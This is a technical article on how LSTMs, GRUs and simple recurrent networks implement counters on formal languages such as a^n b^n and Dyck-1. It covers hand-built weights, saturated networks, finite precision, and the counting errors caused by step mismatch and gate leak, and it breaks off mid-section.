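# Counter-like units in LSTMs trained on counting and bracket languages

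## The languages, the counter machine and the three recurrent cells

A counter-like unit is a single number in a recurrent neural network's memory that rises and falls with a count of the symbols the network has read. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, updates a list of numbers that it carries forward. Researchers have found counter-like units mostly in the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. After training on strings such as aaabbb, or on balanced brackets, an LSTM often has one number that increases by about the same amount at every a or opening bracket and decreases by about that amount at every b or closing bracket. Felix Gers and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs on such strings in 2001. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav later plotted these values in *On the Practical Computational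 Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) and matched them to the counter machine, an older abstract device.

To decide whether such a network really counts, we need to define the task and the correct algorithm exactly and compare them with the network's equations.

### The five languages

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. A network recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. The five languages below differ in how much memory a machine needs to recognise them when it reads each string once, from left to right.

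| Language | Rule | Member | Non-member | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | some a's, then equally many b's | aabb | aabbb | one counter that turns once |
| a^n b^n c^n | the same, then equally many c's | aabbcc | aabbc | two counters |
| Dyck-1 | balanced brackets of one type | `()(())` | `())(()` | one counter, any number of turns |
| Shuffle-k (here k = 2) | k Dyck-1 strings over different bracket types, freely interleaved | `([)]` | `([))` | k counters |
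| Dyck-2 | balanced and properly nested brackets of two types | `([])` | `([)]` | a stack |

A counter turns when it switches between going up and going down. On a^n b^n it turns once, at the first b. On `()()()()` it turns seven times, and the number of turns can grow without limit on longer Dyck-1 strings. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses the term dynamic counting for counting with no bound on the number of turns.

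A string of brackets belongs to Dyck-1 if it meets two conditions, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states separately. No prefix of the string may contain more closing brackets than opening ones, and the whole string must contain equally many of each. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, the running sum must never fall below zero and must end at zero. The non-member in the table, `())(()`, has three brackets of each kind, so it meets the second condition, but it breaks the first at its third symbol, where the sum is −1.

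For a^n b^n c^n a second counter is necessary because checking the b's against the a's uses up the first count. In the machine that Weiss and colleagues give, each a adds one to the first counter, each b takes one from the first and adds one to the second, and each c takes one from the second. (The lecture notes of Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, credit this language to machines with a single counter. That looks like a slip. A single counter does no more than a stack that holds only one kind of symbol, a machine with one stack recognises only context-free languages, and a^n b^n c^n is the standard example of a language that is not context-free.)

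Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2 use the same four symbols, but only Dyck-2 requires brackets of different types to nest. The string `([)]` belongs to Shuffle-2 because the round and square brackets each balance separately, but it breaks Dyck-2's nesting rule. After the prefix `([`, Dyck-2 allows only the square bracket to close, while Shuffle-2 allows either. Counters record how many brackets of each type are open but not the order in which they opened, which Dyck-2 depends on.

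Adding more counters does not enable the machine to recognize Dyck-2. Weiss and colleagues prove this limit for palindromes, and the argument carries over to Dyck-2. A counter that moves by at most one per symbol lies between −m and m after m symbols, so a machine with s states and k counters can be in at most s(2m + 1)^k configurations. There are 2^m ways to open m brackets of two types, and each needs its own closing sequence. For large enough m, there are more opening sequences than configurations. With four states and two counters, for instance, the machine has at most 2,500 configurations after twelve symbols, but there are 4,096 opening sequences. Two different openings must therefore leave the machine in the same configuration, and it will then accept or reject both with the same closing brackets, although those brackets fit only one of them.

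The 2019 experiments of Suzgun and colleagues fit this division. They trained LSTMs on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. The median accuracy was 100% on Dyck-1, 99.35% on Shuffle-2 and 98.14% on Shuffle-6, but the best LSTM reached 1.46% on Dyck-2. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) still uses Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k, for k = 2, 4, 6 and 8, in experiments on transformers instead of recurrent networks.

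### The real-time counter machine

The counter machine is the exact algorithm against which one can hold a network. The definition goes back to Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg in 1968; Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, restates it for readers interested in neural networks. The machine has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and k counters, which are integers that begin at zero. Each symbol triggers one step:

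```
(q, c)  →  ( δ(x_t, q, z(c)),  u(x_t, q, z(c))(c) )
```

Here q is the current state, c is the list of counter values and x_t is the symbol at position t. The function z replaces each counter value with one bit, 0 if the counter is at zero and 1 otherwise. The machine can read its counters only through these bits, so it cannot distinguish a count of 3 from a count of 300. The function δ picks the next state. The function u picks an operation for each counter, which may add a fixed integer, subtract one, or reset the counter to zero. When the string ends, the machine accepts if the combination of its state and zero bits is on a fixed list.

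"Real-time" means the machine takes one step per symbol and does no further computation. The restriction matters because a machine with two counters and unlimited time can simulate any Turing machine. It is also natural here because, as *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) points out, people run sequence models in much the same way.

Weiss and colleagues use a simplified machine that can increase or decrease a counter by one, reset it, or leave it unchanged, depending only on the input symbol. Merrill proves that this machine is strictly weaker than the general one. It cannot recognise a^m b^(2m), which the general machine recognises by adding 2 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. The simplified machine is enough for the first four languages in the table.

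The machine for a^n b^n has three states. It stays in q_a while it reads a's, moves to q_b at the first b, and moves to q_r, a rejecting state it cannot leave, if an a follows a b. Each a adds 1 to the counter and each b subtracts 1. The machine accepts if it ends in q_b with the counter at zero. The machine for Dyck-1 needs only two states. It stays in q_ok unless a closing bracket arrives while the counter is at zero, when it moves permanently to q_r. It accepts if it ends in q_ok with the counter at zero. The table shows the steps of both machines on strings of six symbols.

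| Step | Symbol of aaabbb | State, counter | Symbol of `(()())` | State, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | q_a, 0 | | q_ok, 0 |
| 1 | a | q_a, 1 | `(` | q_ok, 1 |
| 2 | a | q_a, 2 | `(` | q_ok, 2 |
| 3 | a | q_a, 3 | `)` | q_ok, 1 |
| 4 | b | q_b, 2 | `(` | q_ok, 2 |
| 5 | b | q_b, 1 | `)` | q_ok, 1 |
| 6 | b | q_b, 0 | `)` | q_ok, 0 |

Both machines accept. On aaabbbb the first machine would end at −1 and reject. On abab and `())(()`, the counter ends at zero and only the state q_r prevents acceptance. A network that counts perfectly can therefore still give wrong answers if it lacks the small finite-state part that tracks order.

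A network applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its memory, so it can test whether a count is at most 5, while the counter machine can test only whether a count is zero. Merrill shows that counter machines with threshold tests recognise exactly the same languages as those with zero tests.

### The equations of the simple RNN, the GRU and the LSTM

A recurrent cell is a set of equations that computes the new memory from the old memory and the new symbol. The three cells below share some notation. The vector x_t stands for the symbol at position t, usually with a 1 in the place reserved for that symbol and 0 everywhere else. The vector h_t is the hidden state, which goes to both the output layer and the next step. The matrices W and U and the vectors b are the weights, which are learned in training and then stay fixed. The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, and the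 logistic sigmoid σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The sign ∘ means multiplication entry by entry.

The simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, has one equation:

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)
```

The new state is a weighted mixture of the symbol and the old state, passed through a squashing function that keeps every entry of h_t between −1 and 1, however long the string is.

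The gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced in 2014, adds gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, recomputed at each step, that scales what the cell keeps, adds or outputs.

```
z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)              update gate
r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)              reset gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g (r_t ∘ h_{t−1}) + b_g)   candidate
h_t = z_t ∘ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ∘ g_t             new hidden state
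```

The candidate g_t is the proposed new content, and the reset gate r_t controls how much of the old state goes into it. The update gate z_t, which Cotterell and colleagues compare to a mixing valve for hot and cold water, then blends the old state and the candidate. Because both lie between −1 and 1, the new state does too, and this limit is why the GRU has trouble counting.

The LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, the hidden state h_t and the cell state c_t:

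```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g)    candidate
c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ g_t            cell state
h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)                      hidden state
```

The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the result the cell outputs. The three gates lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate and the hidden state lie between −1 and 1. The cell state has no such limits. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) points out that it is the only variable in the LSTM that is not the output of a squashing function. The forget and input gates are independent,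 so the cell can keep nearly all of the old value and add nearly all of the candidate in the same step. Each step can move an entry of c_t at most 1 further from zero, so after t symbols the entry can be anywhere between −t and t, the same range as a counter that moves by one. In the limit where the forget and input gates are 1 and the candidate is 1 or −1, the update adds or subtracts exactly 1.

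The LSTM cell applies a tanh to the count before outputting it, and the gates at the next step depend on this output. The tanh of 0 is 0 and the tanh of 1 is about 0.76, so an empty counter is easy to tell from a non-empty one. But the tanh of 5 and the tanh of 6 both round to 1.000. Weiss and colleagues note that testing for zero is therefore trivial for an LSTM, while comparing two large counters through the tanh is unreliable.

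### Three claims about counting

People have used the sentence "LSTMs can count" for three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that some setting of the weights makes an LSTM count exactly. Writing down such weights proves it. Weiss and colleagues gave a general recipe, and Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, followed it to build a network for a^n b^n by hand that was right on every string up to n = 1,500. In practice, a counter with steps of one stops at 16,777,216 in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because adding 1 to that number gives the same number again. The claim does not cover whether training ever arrives at such weights.

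A second claim is that a particular trained network has a unit that follows the count. The usual evidence is a plot like that of Suzgun and colleagues, who drew the cell state of an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6 beside the true depth of each bracket type. Six of the LSTM's eight units ran parallel to the six depths. Such a plot is good evidence that the count is present, but weaker evidence that the network relies on it. They also found units that tracked the length of the input. Length and count are equal during the a's of a^n b^n, so a plot of that half of the string cannot distinguish them. Showing that a unit is a counter in the full sense also requires showing that the network uses its value as the count, which takes an experiment that changes the value.

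The third claim, that a trained network counts correctly at every length, is far stronger. A single failure refutes it, but no finite set of test strings can establish it. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM with ten memory dimensions on a^n b^n with n up to 100. It worked up to about n = 256, then began to reject correct strings. It misclassifies the string with n = 1,000, even though the plot of its cell state still shows a clear climb and descent.

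Researchers sometimes conflate these claims. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs perform unbounded dynamic counting from near-perfect scores on strings of at most 100 symbols. Three years later, El-Naggar and colleagues repeated the Dyck-1 set-up with ten single-unit LSTMs and tested them on strings of 1,000 symbols. None of the networks got any of these strings right. There is still a gap between what a network can express and what training produces. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) describe trained models as reaching approximate solutions where exact ones exist.

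### Why use a task with a known algorithm

Proposals about what a unit in a large language model does are usually hard to check, because nobody knows which algorithm the model should be running. For a^n b^n, the counter machine gives the correct value at every step of every string. If a unit is the counter, its value should rise in equal steps over the a's, fall in equal steps over the b's, and return to its starting value at the last b. A failure can be located at the first step where the unit's value differs from this prediction by enough to change the output.

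The hand-built network provides a second point of comparison, this time for the weights themselves. Lan and colleagues compare a trained LSTM with their hand-built one. Abudy and colleagues construct or collect such networks for six languages, and require each network's probabilities for the next symbol to match the true ones at every step, rather than only requiring it to identify the most likely symbol.

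A counter is also easier to find in a small network. Suzgun and colleagues kept their networks below ten hidden units, partly to keep them from memorising the training strings and partly so that a person could plot and read everything in them. They found that an LSTM with a single hidden unit can learn Dyck-1 at the lengths they tested. Such a network has only one cell-state entry to search.

Finding a counter supports only a narrow conclusion. Merrill proves that a machine with one counter can check whether a logical formula in prefix notation is well formed, but that no real-time counter machine, with any number of counters, can determine whether the formula is true.

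## Building an exact LSTM counter by hand, and how small errors spoil it

At every step the LSTM computes its new cell state as c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ g_t. When the gates and the candidate sit at their limits, this line is the update rule of an integer counter, and Weiss and colleagues turned that fact into a recipe. Reserve one dimension of the cell state for each counter, then choose the weights so that every symbol produces one of these rows:

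| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add one | 1 | 1 | +1 | c + 1 |
| subtract one | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| leave alone | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, but a large enough positive or negative input brings it as close as needed. Weiss and colleagues regard this as the recipe's practical strength, because the weights only have to push each gate close to one end of its range, which is easier to reach and maintain than an exact value in the middle.

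The gates read the current symbol and the previous hidden state, so the counter operation can depend on more than the symbol. The hidden state shows whether a counter is at zero, and other units can hold the finite-state part of the machine. Weiss and colleagues mention LSTMs trained on a^n b a^n, where each a must increase the count before the b and decrease it afterward. Their simplified counter machine cannot do that, because its operation depends on the symbol alone.

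### A complete network for a^n b^n

Lan and colleagues followed the recipe down to the last weight. Their network predicts the next symbol. The strings come from a random process that adds another a with probability 0.7 and stops adding them with probability 0.3, and a marker, written #, opens and closes each string. The correct prediction then depends only on which of four phases the string is in:

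| Phase | # next | a next | b next |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the opening # | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| after an a | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| after a b, with a's still unmatched | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| after the last b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cell state has three entries, and the input vector has a 1 in the place of the current symbol, in the order #, a, b. Every weight in the cell is zero except these sixteen:

```
candidate      W_g = 127 · [ 1   0   0 ]
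                           [ 1   0   0 ]
                           [ 0   1  −1 ]
input gate     b_i = 127 · [ 1   1   1 ]
forget gate    b_f = 127 · [ 1   1   1 ]
output gate    W_o = 127 · [ 2   0   0 ]
                           [ 0   2   0 ]
                           [ 0   0   2 ]
               b_o = 127 · [−1  −1  −1 ]
```

Lan and colleagues chose 127 by trial. The sigmoid of 127 is less than 10^−55 below 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Biases of 127 keep the input and forget gates at 1 whatever the input symbol, so the update simplifies to c_t = c_{t−1} + g_t. The opening marker sets the first two entries of the cell state to 1. After that, each a adds 1 to the third entry and each b subtracts 1. The cell state is therefore always [1, 1, #a − #b], where #a and #b are the numbers of a's and b's so far.

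The output gate's input is 254 − 127 = 127 at the current symbol's entry and −127 at the other two, so the gate opens that entry and shuts the others. The hidden state shows the first constant after the marker, the second after an a, and the count after a b. The gate masks the count during the a's because the correct prediction there does not depend on it.

A linear output layer then turns the hidden state into three scores, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. There are four phases but only three hidden entries, so Lan and colleagues encode the fourth phase in the bias. After the last b, the count and the whole hidden state are zero, so the bias alone determines the scores. It holds the logarithms of the last row of the phase table. For each column of the weight matrix, they take the logarithms of one of the other rows, subtract the bias, and divide by tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, because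 a 1 in the cell state reaches the output layer as tanh(1). Zero has no logarithm, so they first add 1/16,383 to every probability.

On aabb the network goes through these steps:

| Read | Candidate g | Cell state c | Output gate o | Hidden state h | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [0.76, 0, 0] | a 0.7, # 0.3 |
| a | [0, 0, 1] | [1, 1, 1] | [0, 1, 0] | [0, 0.76, 0] | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
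| a | [0, 0, 1] | [1, 1, 2] | [0, 1, 0] | [0, 0.76, 0] | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| b | [0, 0, −1] | [1, 1, 1] | [0, 0, 1] | [0, 0, 0.76] | b 1 |
| b | [0, 0, −1] | [1, 1, 0] | [0, 0, 1] | [0, 0, 0] | # 1 |

On longer strings the third hidden entry is tanh of a larger count and lies between 0.76 and 1, which only pushes the probability of b closer to 1. Because of the small constant in the logarithms, a b that is certain to come next gets a probability of about 0.9999 instead of 1. Abudy and colleagues want the whole probability distribution to be right, and by that standard the network is off by about one part in ten thousand.

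The weights contain no equivalent of the counter machine's rejecting state q_r. After aabbb the count is −1 and the network predicts the end of the string with near certainty, as it also does after abab. It rejects these strings earlier, by assigning a probability of about 0.00006 to the third b of aabbb and to the second a of abab. Checking every symbol's probability is therefore necessary to decide whether a string is valid, since a test of the last output alone would accept a^n b^(n+1).

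The same components work for other languages. For a^n b^n c^n, two rows of the candidate matrix act as counters, one with +1 for a and −1 for b, and the other with +1 for b and −1 for c. For Dyck-1, the counting row stays the same, with the opening bracket replacing a and the closing bracket replacing b. But the output gate must expose the count after both kinds of bracket, because a closing bracket is legal whenever the depth is above zero.

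### Saturated networks and the LSTM's place among them

One network for one language doesn't show what LSTMs can do in general. To study this, Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, proposed multiplying all the weights of a network by a number N and letting N grow without limit. Each sigmoid then goes to 0 or 1, and each tanh over a weighted input goes to −1 or 1 (or stays at 0 if its input is exactly 0). The result is called the saturated network, a discrete machine that can be compared with automata.

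In a saturated LSTM, each step multiplies an entry of the cell state by 0 or 1 and then adds −1, 0 or 1. After n symbols, k entries can therefore hold at most (2n + 1)^k combinations of values, the same bound as for k counters. The number of bits needed to store such a state grows with log n. Saturated simple RNNs and GRUs have a fixed number of states, however long the string is.

The cell that Lan and colleagues built is already at this saturated limit, so doubling its weights would not change its state. But doubling the output layer's weights would turn probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 into about 0.84 and 0.16, and increasing the weights without bound would push them toward 1 and 0. The saturated account therefore fits machines that accept or reject, but it is of little use for judging whether a network's probabilities are right.

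*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) sorts saturated networks by two properties, one of which is memory, the number of bits needed to describe the state. For an input of length n, this number may stay constant, grow with log n, or grow with n, as it does for a stack. The saturated LSTM is in the log n class, along with counter machines.

The other property is whether a weighted finite automaton can compute the state. Such an automaton has a number on every transition, multiplies the numbers along each path that fits the string, and adds up the results. It can compute #a − #b, but not the same count with a floor at zero, max(#a − #b, 0). This can be shown with a table that has a row for each a^i, a column for each b^j, and the floored count for a^i b^j, max(i − j, 0), in each cell. A weighted automaton with s states can only produce tables of rank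 s or less, and the rank of this table grows without limit as the table gets larger.

A saturated LSTM can compute it, because its input gate can consult the count. Merrill and colleagues keep the forget and output gates at 1, let the candidate be +1 for a and −1 for b, and use this input gate:

```
i_t = σ( N · (10·h_{t−1} − 2·[x_t = b] + 1) )
```

The bracket is 1 if the symbol is b and 0 otherwise. An a always opens the gate. For a b, the gate's input is N(10h_{t−1} − 1). If the count is 1 or more, h_{t−1} is at least 0.76, so the input is large and positive, the gate opens, and the b subtracts one. If the count is zero, the input is −N, so the gate shuts and the count stays at zero.

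That ability separates the LSTM from the related quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN), whose gates depend only on the last few input symbols. A QRNN can count, but the way it updates a count cannot depend on the count's current value. Merrill and colleagues prove that a saturated QRNN with a linear output layer cannot recognise a^n b^n, because a linear function of the count cannot be above a threshold at 0 and below it at both −1 and +1. The saturated LSTM avoids this problem by using two counts that stop at zero, max(#a − #b, 0) and max(#b − #a, 0), and a third unit that records whether an a has ever followed a b. It accepts if all three are zero.

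Unlike the network of Lan and colleagues, this second construction rejects aabbb and abab on its final output. The gates in their network depend only on the current symbol, so its cell computes nothing that a QRNN's cell could not. Their network succeeds because its task is to predict each next symbol, and the count never falls below zero on a correct string.

A stronger output layer lets the QRNN recognize a^n b^n, but it doesn't help with every language. One exception is the language of strings that begin with some a^n b^n, where n is at least 1, and continue in any way. It contains a^j b^j a^j b^j a^j b^j but not a^j b^(j−1) a^j b^(j+1) a^j b^j. If j is larger than the QRNN's window, both strings contain the same windows in a different order. The counters therefore receive the same additions and subtractions and end at the same values, so no output layer can tell the two strings apart.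 A saturated LSTM can, because it can detect when the count first returns to zero and store that information.

Merrill's 2019 paper gives a lower and an upper bound on what saturated LSTMs can recognise. They recognise every language that the simplified counter machine recognises, and none that needs more than logarithmic memory. The upper bound excludes even the language of strings followed by a separator and their own reversal.

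All of this concerns the limit of infinitely large weights. Merrill and colleagues conjecture that it carries over to trained networks. In 2020 they tested the conjecture on strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by less than five, training on strings of up to 64 symbols and testing on up to 2,048. Their first results came from the wrong variant of the QRNN. In the corrected results, the QRNN with a linear output layer reached 100% accuracy at length 64, although in theory it cannot recognise the language. Its accuracy then fell sooner than the other networks' as the strings grew. The theory correctly predicted which network would generalise worst, but a network that fails in the limit can still fit short strings perfectly.

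### The objection from finite precision

So far the cell state could hold any integer. On a real computer it has a fixed number of bits, which makes the LSTM equivalent to a finite automaton. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) gives the argument for simple recurrent networks. A network with m hidden units of k bits each has at most 2^(mk) hidden states. An automaton with one state for each of these, and a transition for each symbol to the state the network would enter next, accepts the same strings as the network.

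The argument does not depend on the update equation, so it also applies to LSTMs. The hand-built network carries six 32-bit numbers from step to step, so it has at most 2^192 states. No finite automaton recognises a^n b^n, because two runs of a's with different lengths must end in the same state, and the automaton then accepts the same b's after both.

A year earlier, Weiss and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about one of the architectures Korsky and Berwick study, the simple RNN with a ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Weiss and colleagues argue that this network counts without bound at finite precision, whereas Korsky and Berwick prove that at finite precision it is a finite automaton.

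The disagreement is about what "finite precision" means. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, follow Weiss and colleagues in taking it to mean that the fractional part of a number has a fixed number of bits, while the integer part has as many as it needs. Merrill's 2019 paper allows a number of bits proportional to log n on strings of length n, which is enough to write down a count up to n. Under either definition, an LSTM can count at any length. Sarrof and colleagues acknowledge that if the integer part also has a fixed size, counting works only up to a bound. Precision also matters for state space models, which are newer recurrent networks with a simpler update. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, find that with fixed-width arithmetic these models recognise only regular languages,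 those that finite automata can recognise, while unbounded precision lets them count.

The objection is strictly correct, but it applies equally to every program on every computer, and it doesn't help predict where the count breaks down. Counting takes few bits, since a 32-bit float holds every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. By contrast, the classic proof that RNNs can simulate any Turing machine stores a stack in the digits of a fraction, and Weiss and colleagues calculate that the same 32 bits run out after about 15 pushes. A finite automaton that handles a^n b^n up to some limit also needs more states, each with its own transitions, every time the limit increases, whereas the hand-built LSTM uses the same sixteen weights at n = 3 and at n = 3,000,000.

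Once the count reaches 2^24, adding 1 no longer changes it, but subtracting 1 still works. The hand-built network would therefore count any longer run of a's as 16,777,216 and predict the end of the string after that many b's. In 16-bit formats the limit is much lower, at 2,048 for ordinary half precision and 256 for bfloat16, which is common in machine learning.

### Step mismatch

A trained network's gates are rarely exactly at their limits. This causes two kinds of error, and the update equation is enough to work out the effect of each. For both, suppose the output layer treats the counter as empty when its value is within half a step of zero.

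Step mismatch is a difference between the amount an a adds and the amount a b removes. Weiss and colleagues illustrate the drift in their trained LSTM with steps of +0.99 and −0.98. After a^n b^n the counter then holds

```
0.99n − 0.98n = 0.01n
```

Half a step is 0.49, so the counter reaches the edge of the accepted range at n = 49, where a^n b^n leaves 0.49 and a^n b^(n+1) leaves −0.49. From n = 50, the string with one extra b leaves a value closer to zero, so the network accepts it and rejects the correct string. At n = 98, the value after a^n b^(n+1) is exactly zero. Past n = 147, the network accepts a^n b^(n+2) instead, and by n = 1,000 it accepts a^1000 b^1010. If the b's take the larger step, the drift has the opposite sign and the network accepts strings with too few b's.

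The figures 0.99 and 0.98 can only be illustrative. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained worked up to about n = 256, and if the mismatch between the two steps was its only error, they differed by about 0.002.

An LSTM that adds 0.6 to its cell state for each a and subtracts 0.6 for each b counts as well as one with steps of 1, provided the output layer is set for that step size. The input gate and the candidate therefore do not have to saturate, as long as their product has the same magnitude for a and b.

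The half-step rule is a convenience, and a real output layer has its own switching point. The output layer that Lan and colleagues built changes its prediction from # to b when the counter is at about 0.40. With steps of +0.99 and −0.98, it would start to fail on a^n b^n at n = 41.

### Leak

The forget gate gets no such freedom. If it sits at a value f slightly below 1, the counter loses a fraction 1 − f of its content at every step, and the larger the count, the more it loses. With steps of exactly 1,

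```
after n a's:            (1 − f^n) / (1 − f)
after n b's more:      −(1 − f^n)² / (1 − f)   ≈   −n²(1 − f)
```

The second line follows from the first because, over the b's, the stored amount shrinks by a factor of f^n, while the b's build up the same sum as the a's did, with a minus sign. The square arises because each step loses 1 − f times the current count, and the counts along a^n b^n add up to n².

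With f = 0.9999, the counter is at −0.487 after a^70 b^70 and at −0.5006 after a^71 b^71. After a^71 b^70 it is at +0.4995, so from n = 71 the network accepts a^n b^(n−1) and rejects a^n b^n. From about n = 123 it accepts strings with two b's too few instead of one, and the gap widens quickly. The counter returns to zero after 476 b's when n = 500 and after 909 when n = 1,000. However many a's the network reads, the counter cannot exceed 1/(1 − f) = 10,000, and from there about 6,931 b's bring it back to zero. The trained network of Lan and colleagues errs in the same direction, accepting a^n b^(n−1) from n = 73.

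In bracket strings, the error from mismatch grows with the number of pairs, however they are arranged, while the error from leak grows with the sum of the depths over the whole string. With f = 0.9999, 71 nested pairs have depths that sum to 5,041, and the counter ends half a step too low. If the same pairs are side by side, as in `()()()`, the depths sum to 71 and the error is 0.007. A leaky counter can therefore handle very long strings as long as they stay shallow. When it fails, it treats a string as finished while a bracket is still open. A counter whose opening steps are too large instead allows one closing bracket too many.

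The errors can also cancel. Consider a network with both faults from above, steps of +0.99 and −0.98 and a forget gate of 0.9999. The mismatch raises the count in proportion to n and the leak lowers it in proportion to n², so the two nearly balance near n = 100. This network handles a^n b^n correctly up to n = 138, almost twice as far as with the leak alone and nearly three times as far as with the mismatch alone. A correct answer at n = 100 is therefore poor evidence that either error is small.

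How far a leaky counter reaches depends on the input z to its forget gate, the number that goes into the sigmoid. For large z, 1 − σ(z) is close to e^(−z). The counter fails when n²e^(−z) reaches one half, which gives

```
n ≈ 0.7 · e^(z/2)
```

| Gate input z | 1 − f | a^n b^n fails near n = |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0025 | 14 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 105 |
| 12 | 0.0000061 | 285 |
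| 14 | 0.00000083 | 775 |
| 16 | 0.00000011 | 2,100 |
| 18 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic | no leak |

Adding 2 to the gate input multiplies the reachable n by about 2.7. Merrill's 2019 paper proves that, for any length, a network of this kind can decide all shorter strings correctly with finite weights. By the formula, a counter that works until n = 1,500 needs a gate input of about 15.3.

Falling short of 1 by the same amount does far less harm in the input gate than in the forget gate. Suppose the forget gate is exactly 1 and the input gate is fully open for b, but the input gate receives an input of only 10 for a. The steps for a and b then differ in size by 0.000045, and the counter works on a^n b^n until about n = 11,000. If the forget gate receives the input of 10 instead, the counter fails at n = 105.

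The zero in the last row of the table comes from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once z reaches about 17 (16.6 or 17.3, depending on how the software computes it), so the gate stops leaking. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2^−24. By the formula, a gate with this value fails near n = 2,900, though rounding in the multiplication shifts the exact figure. A 32-bit forget gate with a constant input therefore either fails within the first few thousand a's or does not leak at all.

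Lan and colleagues write that their network can be shown to be correct for any n, which holds if its gates are exactly 1. The gate inputs are 127, and in real-number arithmetic the sigmoid of 127 is slightly below 1. By the formula, the first failure then comes near n = 3 × 10^27. In 32-bit arithmetic the gates are exactly 1, but the network fails at 2^24 because the count can no longer be stored exactly. Inputs of 127 are also about seven times larger than 32-bit arithmetic needs to round the gates to 1, and the usual training penalties are large for weights of that size.

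## Why GRUs and simple recurrent networks count differently

An LSTM can shut off its leak without changing the size of its steps, because one gate controls what the cell keeps and another controls what it adds. A GRU has a single update gate for both:

```
h_t = z_t · h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) · g_t
```

The weight on the old state h_{t−1} and the weight on the candidate g_t always add up to 1. A GRU that keeps its whole count (z = 1) therefore cannot add to it, and a GRU that gives the candidate a weight of 0.01 forgets 1% of the count in the same step. (Some papers and software swap z and 1 − z, which makes no difference to the argument.)

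### One gate for adding and forgetting

Suppose the gate stays at a fixed value z, and the candidate is +1 for every a and −1 for every b. These candidates count exactly in an LSTM. In a GRU that starts from zero, they give

```
after n a's:           1 − z^n
after n b's more:     −(1 − z^n)²
the same in steps:    −(1 − z^n)² / (1 − z)
```

Each input symbol *a* moves the GRU's state a fraction 1 − z of the remaining distance to 1. If we measure the count in steps of size 1 − z, the error is the same as for an LSTM with a leaky forget gate of f = z.

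The table applies the half-step rule, under which the counter fails once its error exceeds half a step.

| z | Step | Correct up to n = | b's that cancel any run of a's, however long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 7 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 22 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 70 | 6,931 |

With z = 0.99, the state ends 0.46 steps below zero after a^7 b^7 and 0.60 steps below after a^8 b^8. From n = 8, the network accepts a^n b^(n−1) and rejects a^n b^n. The state is only at 0.07 after seven a's, so forgetting makes the count wrong long before the state nears its ceiling of 1.

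Moving z closer to 1 lets a GRU count further, but it also shrinks each step. The reach is about 0.7/√(1 − z), so counting ten times as far takes steps a hundred times smaller. To get to n = 1,000, the step must shrink to about half a millionth, and the output layer must then distinguish that from zero. An LSTM avoids this trade-off because its steps stay as large as before when its forget gate rounds to 1 and the leak stops. Rounding a GRU's update gate to 1 also stops the leak, but it reduces the step to zero, so the unit no longer counts.

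Weiss and colleagues concluded in 2018 that a GRU can learn to count up to a bound it meets in training, but not without limit. The GRU they trained on a^n b^n accepted strings with one b too many from n = 39 onward. With a fixed gate, as in the fixed-gate example, a GRU accepts strings with too few b's, so the trained GRU's gate or candidate must have varied with the state.

### Keeping the step constant

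A GRU can do better if its candidate follows the state. For every a to add the same amount s, the update must satisfy

```
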